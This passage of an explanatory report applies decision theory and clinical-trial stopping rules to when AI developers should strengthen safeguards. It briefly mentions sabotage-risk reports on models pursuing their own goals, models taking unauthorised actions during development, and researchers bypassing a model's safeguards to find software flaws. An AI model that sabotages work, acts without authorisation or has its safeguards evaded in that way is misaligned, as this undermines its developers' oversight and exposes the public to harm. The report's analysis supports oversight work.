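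Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might return to ASL-2 if it found that the model had not crossed the threshold.

### The grey zone

Nine months later, Anthropic still did not know how dangerous its models were in biology. Explaining its February 2026 policy rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of its quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that the company had supported had not settled the matter.

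Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, called this the "grey zone". He said the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought it had been a mistake to expect a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act.

A rule-out trigger fires when a model enters the grey zone, and a rule-in trigger fires when it leaves. For biology, the two were at least nine months apart, and Anthropic released stronger models during that time. If it had waited for proof, it would have released them all under ASL-2.

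Anthropic escalated to ASL-3 early and says it did so at reasonable cost. It was much less sure it could do the same at higher levels, where its old policy could have required it to defend its weights against state-backed attackers or stop development. It pointed out that the research organisation RAND considers its own highest standard of security for model weights impossible to reach at present. Karnofsky argued that a company that paused alone on inconclusive evidence would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. He added that the prospect of a pause put pressure on assessors to find that models had not crossed the threshold.

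These are good reasons not to make a long pause the automatic response to doubt, but much weaker reasons to wait for proof before adding classifiers. One policy can use different triggers for different safeguards, requiring stronger evidence when a false alarm would do more harm relative to a miss.

Anthropic has also acted without first settling the doubt. Its old policy required a detailed case about the risk of models pursuing their own goals once a model reached AI R&D-4, a threshold for AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had already committed to writing one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than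 Opus 4.5. When a safeguard takes as little effort as a report, a developer can replace the difficult threshold with one that is easy to check.

### Precaution, alerts and margins

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In the system card, which reports its safety tests, OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2026, OpenAI also took precautions when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A few weeks later, it concluded that the model had reached that level.

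OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document of May 2026, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. It presents this as an example of a safety margin, not as a rule for future cases. The older *Preparedness Framework* doesn't say which way the Safety Advisory Group should lean when the evidence is inconclusive, or which safeguards apply while the group waits for more research.

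The companion document also says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, although passing them does not establish that it has. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus is unlikely to be much help to a novice, but one that answers them all might not be much help either. Such tests are useful for a rule-out trigger, but no score on them can set off a rule-in trigger, so a developer that relied only on them and waited for proof would never strengthen its safeguards.

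Google DeepMind's alert thresholds address a different kind of doubt, about how much models will improve before the next round of tests. In the February 2025 version of its framework, an alert threshold is a score indicating that a model may reach a dangerous level before the company tests again. Later that year, the company's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for the first level of cybersecurity risk, but not the level itself. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes early-warning evaluations as the core of the current version. An update in April 2026 added "tracked capability levels" to identify less extreme risks sooner.

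The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) covers more sources of error. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, weak elicitation, and the chance that attackers will get round the safeguards. The Code also mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments, so a developer whose early snapshots have consistently scored too low should use a larger margin. The Code gives no figure, so each company has to decide what margin is appropriate and justify it.

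A margin also causes more false alarms. Suppose the developer in the earlier example expects that a model's success rate could double before the next test, so it wants to rule out a rate of 4% today instead of 8%. With 100 tasks, it could do that only if the model failed every one, and the share of tolerable models that set off the alert would rise from 14% to 87%. That might be acceptable if an alert means more frequent testing, as it did for Gemini, but it would be hard to justify if an alert meant halting development. A wide margin therefore needs a large test. Running 200 tasks would lower that share to about 57%.

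### A threshold that waits for months of evidence

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement comes close to a pure rule-in trigger. A model can reach it by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent" (OpenAI's leading indicator) or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months (the lagging indicator). OpenAI's example of one generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would have to take about four weeks. Like OpenAI's other Critical thresholds, this one calls for a halt to development.

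A new model can arrive early because one idea worked unusually well, so waiting for a few months of data helps show whether the speed-up will last. A halt is also the most expensive response in the framework, which is a reason to want strong evidence. But OpenAI's stated concern is that new abilities and risks could emerge too fast for its oversight to keep up. If that happened, the company would still be collecting evidence when it most needed the safeguards.

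*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 critique, argues that the trigger would fire too late. It estimates that about three years' worth of progress would happen before the trigger fired, assuming that "several months" means six and that the speed-up stays at exactly five times. Those assumptions actually give two and a half years, which still supports the argument. The figure would be higher if the speed-up kept growing, as the critique expects. It also dismisses the leading indicator as too late, since a model would already have to be better at research than the best people.

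Its other main objection is that nobody could tell whether the condition had been met. OpenAI does not define a generation of improvement, say how to compare one release with another or specify the number of months. The critique cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast developers are learning to train models more efficiently, which it calls the best-measured trend in the field. Even there, the 95% interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of about three. With measurements that uncertain, months could pass before anyone agreed that a fivefold speed-up had begun.

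OpenAI's framework provides some earlier protection. It requires stronger security once a model reaches the High level, meaning that its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It also requires additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" a Critical level, so OpenAI could act on a forecast without waiting for the months of data. However, the framework doesn't specify how to make the forecast or how probable reaching that level must be for the safeguards to apply.

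Under Anthropic's own threshold for AI research, an expected doubling of progress counts as much as an observed one. Automation need only be a plausible cause of the doubling, so the company doesn't have to separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and computing power, which would be very hard. The policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be that the doubling has happened or will happen.

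The choice of level can matter as much as the burden of proof. METR's interval for the speed-up at Anthropic includes a doubling, so a rule-out trigger set at a doubling would fire and a rule-in trigger would not. Neither would fire if set at a fivefold speed-up, which is well above the interval, although the two companies use somewhat different baselines.

OpenAI may change its threshold, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. The critique proposes a replacement that outsiders could check, which is to halt when METR's estimate of a model's 50% time horizon passes two months. That horizon is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The critique uses two months because a good researcher might need about that long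 to write a paper that a leading conference accepts, though it describes the figure as somewhat arbitrary.

This would be much easier to check than "a superhuman research-scientist agent". But tasks that take a person two months are expensive to create, so a test would probably contain few of them and the interval would be wide. The proposal does not specify what should happen if the best estimate is six weeks and the interval runs from three weeks to three months. A rule-out trigger would halt development in that case, while a rule-in trigger would allow it to continue until the whole interval was above two months.

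## Weigh a false alarm against a missed danger

If the best estimate is six weeks, the limit is two months and the interval reaches three months, whether a developer should halt depends on how much would be lost in a needless halt and how much harm a missed danger would do. Decision theory uses these two losses to calculate the probability of danger above which escalating is the better choice.

### The break-even probability

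Let p be the probability that the model needs stronger safeguards. A developer that escalates has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. A developer that keeps its existing safeguards has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Escalating is better when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

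If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability of danger is 1/51, or about 2%. A developer that is 95% sure its model is harmless should then still escalate, because the remaining 5% is above the break-even point. The break-even probability is 17% if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times as bad.

C_miss is the harm that the stronger safeguards would have prevented, minus the burden they would have imposed, so it is smaller than the total harm of a catastrophe. If the safeguards would stop half of all attacks, C_miss excludes the harm from the other half. If attackers could do the same damage with another company's unprotected model, C_miss is smaller still and the break-even point rises.

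A developer can also do this calculation for each safeguard separately. For example, if a misuse filter causes a loss of 1 unit and would prevent 500 units of harm from a dangerous model, it is worth adding at any probability of danger above 0.2%. Halting development as well might cause a further loss of 100 units and prevent another 250 units of harm, so it is worth doing only above 40%. At a probability of 5%, the developer should add the filter and continue development.

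### How test results change the probability

Before testing, a developer already has some idea of how likely the model is to be dangerous, perhaps from how its predecessor did. This is the prior. Test results change it through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are if the model is dangerous than if it is not. The calculation uses odds, p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

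odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

In the earlier example of 50 independent tasks, a tolerable model succeeds 2% of the time and a dangerous one 8%. If the model fails every task, the likelihood ratio is 0.92^50 / 0.98^50, or about 0.04. Each success in place of a failure multiplies the ratio by about 4.3.

| Successes in 50 tasks | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger if the prior was 5% | If it was 20% | If it was 50% |
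|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.9% | 4.3% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 3.9% | 16% | 44% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 15% | 45% | 77% |
| 4 | 14 | 42% | 78% | 93% |

With a break-even of 2%, a developer whose prior probability of danger is 20% can clear the model only if the model fails every task, which the 95% rule-out trigger also required. A developer with a 5% prior can accept one success, while one with a 50% prior can't clear the model on any result and needs a longer test. Two committees with different priors can therefore read the same score correctly and still disagree about clearing the model, so each should write down its prior before the results arrive.

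Weak elicitation makes reassuring results less informative. If it cuts a dangerous model's success rate from 8% to 4%, 50 straight failures have a likelihood ratio of 0.36 instead of 0.04. A developer that initially saw a 20% chance that the model was dangerous would still see an 8% chance, and no score would justify keeping the existing safeguards.

### When another look is worth the delay

Running more tests is worth the delay only if the results could change the decision. Suppose the prior probability of danger was 20% and the model succeeded once, so the probability is now 4.3%. Escalating now has an expected loss of 0.96 false alarms. The developer could instead run 50 new tasks first. If the model succeeded on at most one of them, the probability of danger would fall below 1% and the developer would keep its existing safeguards. If it succeeded on two or more, the developer would escalate.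 This rule has an expected loss of about 0.43 false alarms, including the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. The extra tests are therefore worth running if the delay does less harm than about half a false alarm.

If the model had succeeded four times, the probability would be 78%. Even 50 straight failures would only lower it to 13%, so the developer should escalate at once. The developer might still run the tests to find out which safeguards to use.

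The harm from a delay depends on whether the model has been released. Holding back an unreleased model mostly hurts its developer and future users. If the public is already using the model under the old safeguards, testing prolongs their exposure to any danger. In the example, if the harm from a miss built up evenly over a year, a month's exposure would be about 0.18 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer could avoid most of that harm by applying the stronger safeguards while it tests.

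Results also go out of date. Kinniment and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured largely on software work, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows by about a fifth in a month (2^(1/3.6) ≈ 1.21) and tenfold in a year. A finished model doesn't improve while testers study it, but its successors do. A year-long study ends too late to help decide on safeguards for the model it began with.

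### What a false alarm costs, and who pays

Safeguards impose about the same burden whether or not the model turns out to need them, so a developer can estimate the burden of a false alarm even from justified escalations.

Narrow misuse filters have become cheap to run. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version, from 2025, added 23.7% to computing costs and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that screens every exchange with a check of the model's internal activity, which takes very little computing, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that takes more. The replacement adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses about 0.05% of harmless queries. The developer pays for the computing or passes the cost on to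 customers.

Averages like these hide the burden on specialists. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found that the first version of their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a general chemistry test but 26% of those in a much harder one. They expected larger classifiers to do better.

Broad filters disrupt far more legitimate work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, so it blocked almost all biology requests. Blocked requests went to a weaker model, which is better for the user than a refusal. Anthropic said at launch that its filters for all subjects combined were triggering in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months, and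 that the company accepted many false positives because misuse could be catastrophic. In August it rewrote the filter's rules and cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional drug developers could not use the model for their work. This may eventually harm patients if it delays treatments.

Delays hurt the developer and customers waiting for the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

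In cybersecurity, a false alarm can make people less safe. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix their own weaknesses. If attackers already have comparable tools, this leaves organisations with unpatched software vulnerable. A developer should therefore not assume that a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm in every field.

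One escalation in 2026 was a false alarm by the developer's own account. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one exploit in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the order prevented very little harm. The filter Anthropic added in response also flags harmless coding requests more often.

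False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning, which may come from a different company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, writes that the model's over-blocking "became a running joke". Concealing restrictions damages credibility further. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to make visible the restrictions it had placed on using Fable 5 to develop other AI models.

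### What a miss costs

OpenAI planned for two ways a model like Astra could cause severe harm. Malicious people could use it for attacks, or the model could take unauthorised actions of its own. Unauthorised actions can happen while the model is still in development, so a developer can't avoid every missed danger by delaying a release.

A developer can recover from some misses. If it notices misuse early, it can close the account, tighten the filter and help the victim repair the damage. But it can't bring back the dead, recall a pathogen that has begun to spread or retrieve stolen weights. Checking the evidence often reduces the harm from a miss only when the developer can still act on what it finds. If the harm would be permanent, the evidence has to trigger the safeguards before it happens. A false alarm can also do permanent harm, such as the death of a patient whose treatment came too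 late, but the developer can usually lift the safeguard itself.

Most of the harm from a missed danger falls on people outside the company. The developer might face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, but it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a miss would harm society 50 times as much as a false alarm but would harm the developer only five times as much. A developer that counted only its own losses would wait until the probability of danger reached 17%, when it should have acted at 2%.

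### How trials express the same weighing

Trial statisticians seldom write down how bad each error would be. They account for it when they set how much evidence a board needs to stop a trial, which is why boards usually need less evidence of harm than of benefit.

If a board wrongly stops a trial for benefit, doctors may give patients a useless drug for years, and it may be hard to recruit people for another trial. The result also has to convince outsiders. If the board wrongly stops for harm, patients may lose a treatment that would have helped them, though its benefit is still unproven. If it continues with a harmful drug, it injures volunteers who relied on it for protection. The board doesn't have to prove harm beyond doubt, because patients have little reason to keep taking a drug once it is unlikely to do more good than harm. But it may reasonably want more evidence when the suspected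 harm is minor and the drug might save lives.

Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of detecting an effect of a certain size, using a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. A result exactly on that boundary is about three times as probable if the effect is real as if there is none. If the board accepts a 10% level for harm of the same size, a result on the boundary is only a third as probable if the harm is real as if there is none. The lower bar therefore reduces the required likelihood ratio ninefold. With the same prior, this is equivalent to treating a miss as nine times as bad, relative to a false alarm, as before.

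Escalating safeguards usually has less serious downsides than ending a trial, which is a reason to accept even weaker evidence. But halting a model's development is more like ending a trial.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

One objection is that these inputs are guesses. No one has observed how often a model at a given threshold leads to a catastrophe, and putting a guess into a formula can make it look like an empirical result.

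Whether or not a developer strengthens its safeguards, it is implicitly judging how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous and keeps the existing safeguards, it is acting as if a miss is at most 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Writing the ratio down lets other people dispute it. The developer only needs to know whether its probability of danger is above or below the break-even point, where both choices have the same expected harm, so a range is often enough.

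In forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected, the median probability of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.4 percentage points higher if models greatly helped novices in the laboratory. If that difference is accurate and each outbreak does $1 trillion of damage, the increase adds $4 billion a year in expected harm. One developer's safeguards might prevent 5% to 50% of that harm, or $200 million to $2 billion. If those safeguards cost $20 million a year, a figure chosen only for the example, the break-even probability of danger is between 1% and 10%. A developer that puts the probability of danger between 15% and 40% should escalate, because even 15% is above the highest break-even.

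If the developer's estimate is 3%, the ranges don't settle whether to trigger the safeguards, but they do show that the thing to investigate is how much of the harm the safeguards would prevent. If nobody can narrow that down in time, the developer has to use a default, which the calculation can't supply.

The method fails more seriously when a miss could mean human extinction. If the loss entered into the formula is large enough, the break-even probability falls below any that a test could rule out, so every model triggers every safeguard, including a halt. Someone else can enter an equally vast benefit, such as the cures that advanced AI might find, or argue that a halt would let a more reckless developer take the lead. The answer then depends on which speculative outcomes people include. A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe is easier to apply in such cases, though someone still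 has to choose it.

The people supplying the figures may also want a particular answer. A company that wants to release its model can lower the prior, understate the harm or exaggerate the downsides of the safeguards. Agreeing on the ranges before testing makes this harder, but the company can still choose biased ranges.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Another objection, which would hold even if everyone agreed on the numbers, is that the formula adds up losses that fall on different people. Users and shareholders gain from a release, while an attack could kill people who never agreed to the risk. A favourable total doesn't give a company the right to impose that risk on them. On this view, how much risk is acceptable is a political judgement, and people who could be harmed should have a say in it through institutions that answer to them.

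A public body should set the limit on acceptable risk, but calculation is still useful for checking whether a system meets it. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant. That figure was the commission's judgement about how much risk those people should have to accept. Engineers could then estimate whether a particular reactor met the goal.

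For frontier AI, companies still make most of these judgements. When the US government intervened over Fable 5, Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. The company proposed scoring each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Such scores would help a government estimate the harm from missing a dangerous jailbreak, but the government would still have to decide how many blocked researchers or delayed treatments to accept to prevent such a miss.

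## Set boundaries for a planned series of looks

Once a developer has decided how many false alarms and misses it can accept, it has to keep to those limits as results come in. One cutoff is enough for a single test on a fixed set of data. If the developer checks the results several times and would act on any one check, the same cutoff produces more errors than planned, so the developer needs a boundary designed for the whole series of looks.

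### How repeated looks add up

Statisticians usually express an interim result as a z-score, which measures how far the result is from what they would expect if there were no effect:

z = (observed result − result expected with no effect) / standard error

The standard error is the typical size of chance variation in the result. In an uplift trial, the observed result might be the difference in success rates between people with and without a model, and the expected result would be zero. The conventional 5% test uses cutoffs of 1.96 and −1.96 because, if the model makes no difference, chance alone pushes z above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5% of trials.

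*Lecture 4*, from a University of Washington course on monitoring trials, gives the error rates for a team that repeats this test at equally spaced looks. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five looks, 19.3% after ten and 24.8% after 20, and it approaches 100% as the looks continue. About half of these false alarms point toward danger, so a developer that reacts only to signs of danger would have about a 7% chance of a false alarm over five looks.

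The false-alarm rate rises fairly slowly because each look includes the data from earlier looks. If the results were independent, the chance of a false alarm would be 22.6% with five looks and 64% with 20. A developer can reach these higher rates by testing successive snapshots of a model on new tasks and judging each result on its own. Pooling the scores doesn't fix this if the snapshots differ in ability. The boundaries below are for repeated looks at one version of a model.

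### Three boundaries for five looks

The table gives the z-score that a result must reach, in either direction, at each of five equally spaced looks. All three boundaries keep the total chance of a false alarm at about 5%.

| Boundary | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |
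| Haybittle–Peto | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.96 |

Pocock's boundary (1977) raises the cutoff by the same amount at every look. *Interim Boundaries or Guidelines* (Wittes, 2022) describes it as a request to stop as early as possible without raising the error rate. The drawback is that a trial that finishes with a z-score of 2.2 fails under this boundary, though it would have succeeded without early looks. To make up for the stricter final cutoff, the trial needs more patients. In one example from the University of Washington, a trial needs 165 patients per group with no interim looks and 195 with four looks and a Pocock-type boundary. Pocock recommends against using his own boundary.

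The O'Brien–Fleming boundary (1979) starts very high and falls. At look k of K, the cutoff is

c × √(K/k)

where c is 2.04 for five looks, so the first cutoff is 2.04 × √5, or 4.56. The formula comes from treating the evidence as a running total, which is the z-score multiplied by the square root of the share of the data collected so far. The boundary for that total is 2.04 at every look. To stop at the first look, a fifth of the data must therefore supply as much evidence as the whole trial would need. This discourages early stopping, and it costs little, since the trial in the example would need only 168 patients per group.

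The Haybittle–Peto boundary keeps the z-score cutoff at about 3 until the last look, when it drops to near the ordinary 1.96. It is easy to explain and works however the looks are timed. A board that uses it will continue unless the interim results are extreme. Because the cutoff drops suddenly, though, a z-score of 2.5 at the fourth look would not be enough to stop, but 2.1 at the fifth and last would count as success. This is odd, because the last fifth of the data would have shown a slight effect in the opposite direction. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary falls as steeply as it can without causing this problem.

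### Spending the error over time

The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks. In real trials, boards meet when their members are available, and patients' heart attacks don't occur at regular intervals. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed fixing the rate at which a trial uses up its allowance for false alarms (alpha). Under this method, called alpha spending, the board calculates a new cutoff at each look from the allowance available by then.

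The calculation uses the information fraction, t, which is the share of the planned data collected so far. In a trial that counts deaths, t is the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. For a test of an AI model, t should be based on the effective sample size, not the number of runs.

For a test in one direction with a total allowance of α, the two standard functions give the amount spent by time t:

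O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 × [1 − Φ(z(α/2) / √t)]

Pocock type: α × ln[1 + (e − 1)t]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z(α/2) is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α/2. When α is 0.05, z(α/2) is 1.96.

| Share of planned data | O'Brien–Fleming type has spent | Pocock type has spent |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0001 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 0.0056 | 0.031 |
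| 75% | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Halfway through, the Pocock type has used 62% of the false-positive allowance and the O'Brien–Fleming type 11%. At each look, software sets the cutoff so that an ineffective treatment's chance of crossing for the first time equals the part of the allowance assigned to that look.

In a University of Washington example, a trial has 200 expected deaths, and the allowed chance of a false positive for benefit is 2.5%. The board happens to meet after 58 deaths, after 110, and at the end. With O'Brien–Fleming-type spending, the cutoffs are 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97. If the second meeting had come later, its cutoff would have been lower, but the total chance of a false positive would still be 2.5%.

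The timing of the looks can't depend on the results. If a board calls an extra meeting because the last figures looked alarming, the calculation behind the boundaries no longer holds. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline on trials that change in response to interim data, allows small departures from the planned timing so that boards can meet on set dates. A developer could similarly schedule a look for every Friday, however many tasks its testers have finished, but it shouldn't bring the next look forward because the current score is close to the boundary.

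### Alarms need a different shape

Researchers have good reasons not to stop a trial early for benefit. Staff may still be learning the protocol, and a short trial provides little evidence about side effects or long-term results. These reasons mostly don't apply to decisions about protecting people from a suspected danger.

Boards can therefore set separate boundaries for benefit and harm. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats prevent sudden death, the investigators were so sure of the drugs that they proposed testing only for benefit. The board instead set allowances of 0.025 each for benefit and harm. It spread half of each allowance evenly over the trial and kept the other half for the end. When about a sixth of the expected events had occurred, the results reached the cutoff for harm, which was 2.97. An O'Brien–Fleming-type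 cutoff at that point would have been about 5.5. In the follow-up trial, CAST II, the board doubled the allowance for harm to 0.05 and kept the allowance for benefit at 0.025.

Repeated checks for harm also produce false alarms, as the FDA notes, so even a lenient harm boundary should account for the number of looks.

The O'Brien–Fleming shape suits alarms badly, as the likelihood ratio shows. Suppose a developer plans five looks at a model whose danger is large enough that a single conventional test on all the data would detect it 90% of the time. The table shows how much evidence of danger each boundary requires and how soon it would detect the danger.

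| Boundary | Likelihood ratio needed at look 1 | Likelihood ratio needed at look 5 | Dangerous models caught at look 1 | Caught by look 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 12 | 13 | 17% | 39% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 260 | 3.9 | 0.1% | 12% |
| Haybittle–Peto | 27 | 3.0 | 6% | 19% |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires evidence 67 times as strong at the first look as at the last. With the same prior, this amounts to treating an early false alarm as 67 times worse, relative to a miss, than a late one. Requiring somewhat stronger evidence early on makes sense, since more data are coming and waiting may avoid a needless escalation. But if the public is already using the model, an early alarm can prevent more harm than a late one.

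A developer can make its boundary more sensitive by allowing more false alarms overall or by using more of the allowance at the start. If it reserved the whole 5% for signs of danger, a constant cutoff of 2.12 would catch 25% of these dangerous models at the first look and 51% by the second. If it accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first look alone, the cutoff for that look would be 1.28, which would catch 57% of them immediately. That would be reasonable for a misuse filter that slightly inconveniences users, but a poor choice for a halt to development.

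Wittes also describes a boundary meant to discourage stopping even more. One version requires a z-score of 4 at two looks in a row. Developers should be wary of copying this kind of confirmation rule, because it requires an extra round of testing before every alarm.

### Futility and conditional power

Boards also need a way to tell when a trial has little chance of succeeding. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability that the final result will cross the boundary, given the results so far and an assumption about the data still to come:

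conditional power = 1 − Φ[(c − z√t − θ(1 − t)) / √(1 − t)]

Here c is the final cutoff, z is the current z-score, and θ is what the z-score would be, on average, at the end of the trial if the assumed effect were real.

The estimated chance of success depends heavily on how the remaining patients are assumed to respond. Suppose a trial planned with 90% power has a z-score of 0.5 at the halfway point. It has a 51% chance of success if the remaining patients respond as well as the planners hoped, but a 4% chance if they respond like the patients so far. A rule that stops the trial when this chance is below 20% would continue it under the first assumption and end it under the second, so the plan has to specify which to use.

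A stopping rule also has to specify which data to use. Biogen was running two trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, with a rule to declare futility halfway if the conditional power of each was below 20%, calculated from the pooled results. The figures were 0% and 12%, and the board followed the rule. But one trial was trending towards harm and the other towards benefit, and the conditional power of the more favorable trial was 59% when calculated from its own data. The FDA later said it would have been more appropriate not to declare futility, and Wittes thinks the board should have departed from the rule. A developer that averaged a model's effect on laboratory work with its effect on written tasks could hide a danger in the same way.

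A futility rule can be binding or non-binding. A binding rule requires the board to stop the trial whenever the results meet it. This stops some ineffective treatments that would otherwise have succeeded by luck at the end, so the designers can lower the bar for success slightly. If the board then ignores the rule, the false-positive rate is higher than the design allows. With a non-binding rule, the designers set the bar as if nobody will stop for futility, so the board can continue without raising the false-positive rate above that limit. The FDA recommends non-binding rules in its E20 draft because boards may also need to consider safety or other outcomes. According to Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*, the FDA's final 2019 guidance on adaptive trials also allows boards to depart from the planned algorithm.

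Conditional power would help a developer decide whether an uplift trial is worth finishing. A low figure means the trial is unlikely to prove that the model is dangerous, which can happen simply because too few people succeed in either group, as in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. It doesn't show that the model is safe, so a developer that stops such a trial for futility should treat the question as unanswered and look for a better test.

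### The Bayesian answer to repeated looks

Bayesian monitoring uses the calculation from the previous section. The board starts with a prior, updates it with the data and stops when the probability of an effect passes a fixed level, such as 97.5%. Under this approach, repeated looks need no correction because the probability depends only on the prior and the data, not on the number of looks. If the prior is accurate, the effect will be real in at least 97.5% of the trials that stop after passing that level.

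However, the chance of a false alarm on a treatment that does nothing still rises with each look. With a prior so vague that it adds no information, the probability of an effect in a given direction reaches 97.5% exactly when z reaches 1.96, so five looks give the same 7% chance of a false alarm as before. The two figures are consistent because the 7% is the share of useless treatments that set off an alarm, while the 97.5% is the minimum share of alarms that are right, averaged over the effects that are plausible under the prior.

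A sceptical prior makes a Bayesian rule stricter early on. If the prior is centred on no effect and carries as much weight as a quarter of the planned data, a probability of 97.5% requires a z of 2.94 at the first of five looks and 2.19 at the last. The cutoff falls because the data gradually outweigh the prior, but it falls much less steeply than the O'Brien–Fleming boundary.

A sceptical prior is sensible for a new drug, since many promising drugs fail. It is harder to justify for a new AI model whose predecessor came close to a capability threshold. A prior based on that predecessor would make early signs of danger more convincing, so the rule would trigger stronger safeguards sooner. The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on the prior being reasonable. A developer can guard against a biased prior by publishing it, along with how often the rule would trigger stronger safeguards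 for a harmless model and how often it would miss a dangerous one.

### When misses are worse than false alarms

All the boundaries so far start from a limit on false alarms. A critic could object that limiting missed dangers matters more when one might do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. Clinical trials prioritize limiting false alarms because their original purpose was to stop useless treatments from reaching patients. A developer that copies the method without changing the goal protects itself from the inconvenience of unnecessary safeguards, while the public bears whatever risk remains.

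The objection is right about the usual settings, but the same methods can be used to set the miss rate instead. The developer assumes the model is dangerous and clears it only if its results fall far enough below what a dangerous model would achieve. Repeated looks increase the risk of error here too. If the developer looks five times, with a 2.5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model each time, its overall chance of doing so is about 7%. A team could easily make this mistake by repeating its tests until one of them looked reassuring.

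The O'Brien–Fleming shape works well for this decision. At the first of five looks, the results would have to be 4.56 standard errors below the dangerous level to clear the model, so a lucky early result would almost never clear it. By the last look, 2.04 standard errors would be enough. The drawback is that harmless models take longer to clear. If the planned data would give a single test a 90% chance of clearing a harmless model, only about 12% of harmless models would be cleared by the second look.

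A developer can therefore set two boundaries, one that raises an alarm and is easy to reach early, and one that clears the model and is hard to reach early. While the results fall between them, testing continues, with holding measures (temporary protections that apply until the evidence is settled) in place if the developer uses a rule-out trigger. If the planned data run out before the results reach either boundary, the model keeps the stronger safeguards under a rule-out trigger and the existing ones under a rule-in trigger.

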